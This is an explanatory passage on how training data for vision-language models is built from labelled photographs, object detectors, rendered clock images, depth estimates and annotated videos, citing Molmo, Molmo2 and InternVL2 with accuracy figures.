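Questions about which objects are present are easy to generate from labelled photographs, because the labels already supply the answers. Ogezi and Shi counted the examples in the question sets used to train InternVL2, a family of open VLMs. Of the 30.7 million examples, 29 million were yes-or-no questions based on Objects365, a collection of labelled photographs. The sets about position were tiny by comparison.

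A detector can extend this to unlabelled pictures. Deitke and colleagues ran one on web images, chose the kind of object it found most often in each, and turned the number of confident detections into a counting question. This gave 36,000 training images with counts from zero to ten, along with the centre of each object. People checked the test images, 120 for each count from two to ten, but not the training images. Unlike a captioner, a detector doesn't leave out objects for being too dull to mention, but it still misses small or hidden ones and can find only the kinds of object it was trained to find.

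Rendered pictures need no detector, because the answer is an input to the program that draws them. Deitke and colleagues generated 826,000 pictures of watches, with about 160,000 different faces. They set each watch to a random time, so photographers' preference for ten past ten did not influence the times shown. They then tested Molmo on clocks in real photographs and film scenes, which look very different from watches on plain backgrounds.

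| Model | Time read correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 9.1% |
| Molmo (7B-D) | 68.2% |
| A model built only to read clocks | 78.9% |

These models are from 2024, but the gap shows how much a skill can depend on whether anyone supplied the fact. The watches didn't affect Molmo's other skills overall, and its average over the 11 tests was 76.9% with and without them. Software-drawn charts, tables and documents had a broader effect. A language model wrote the code for 255,000 of them and used the code to write the questions. Leaving out these images lowered the average to 75.8%.

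Rendering works less well for ordinary scenes. Ogezi and Shi used real images because, they report, models trained on pictures of simple shapes or artificial three-dimensional scenes have generalised poorly to photographs. A clock is probably easier, since only the angles of the hands matter and they mean the same thing on every dial. A kitchen varies in many more ways than a program is likely to cover.

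Depth data is another possible source, because it shows which object is nearer the camera whether or not anyone mentions it. The evidence so far is indirect. SpaceLLaVA, a model trained on estimated distances between objects, averaged 62.5% on the position tests that Ogezi and Shi used, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL averaged 79.2% before they trained it further. The two models differ in much besides distance data, and the tests cover relations such as "under" and "left of" more than distances in metres. The estimated distances also come from a model, which can make systematic errors, whereas a depth sensor would measure distance directly.

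Video supplies labels for time because it records what happens before and after. For *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people describe 104,000 videos aloud, prompted by set questions about how objects and events change. The earlier Molmo model then added visual details from single frames, so these captions are only partly human. *Molmo2* also reuses tracking data from six older collections, in which people or software had marked each object from frame to frame. The team used these marks to make 49,000 pointing and counting examples without a caption, by taking the first frame in which an object appears and choosing a point on it.

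People also answered more than 650,000 requests to find things in videos by clicking on the right place in the right frame. The resulting model counted correctly in 35.5% of test videos, against 29.6% for Qwen3-VL, though the two also differ in design and other training data. A language model wrote the requests from captions by an early version of Molmo2. The captions therefore influenced what people looked for, and an object missing from them was less likely to get a request.
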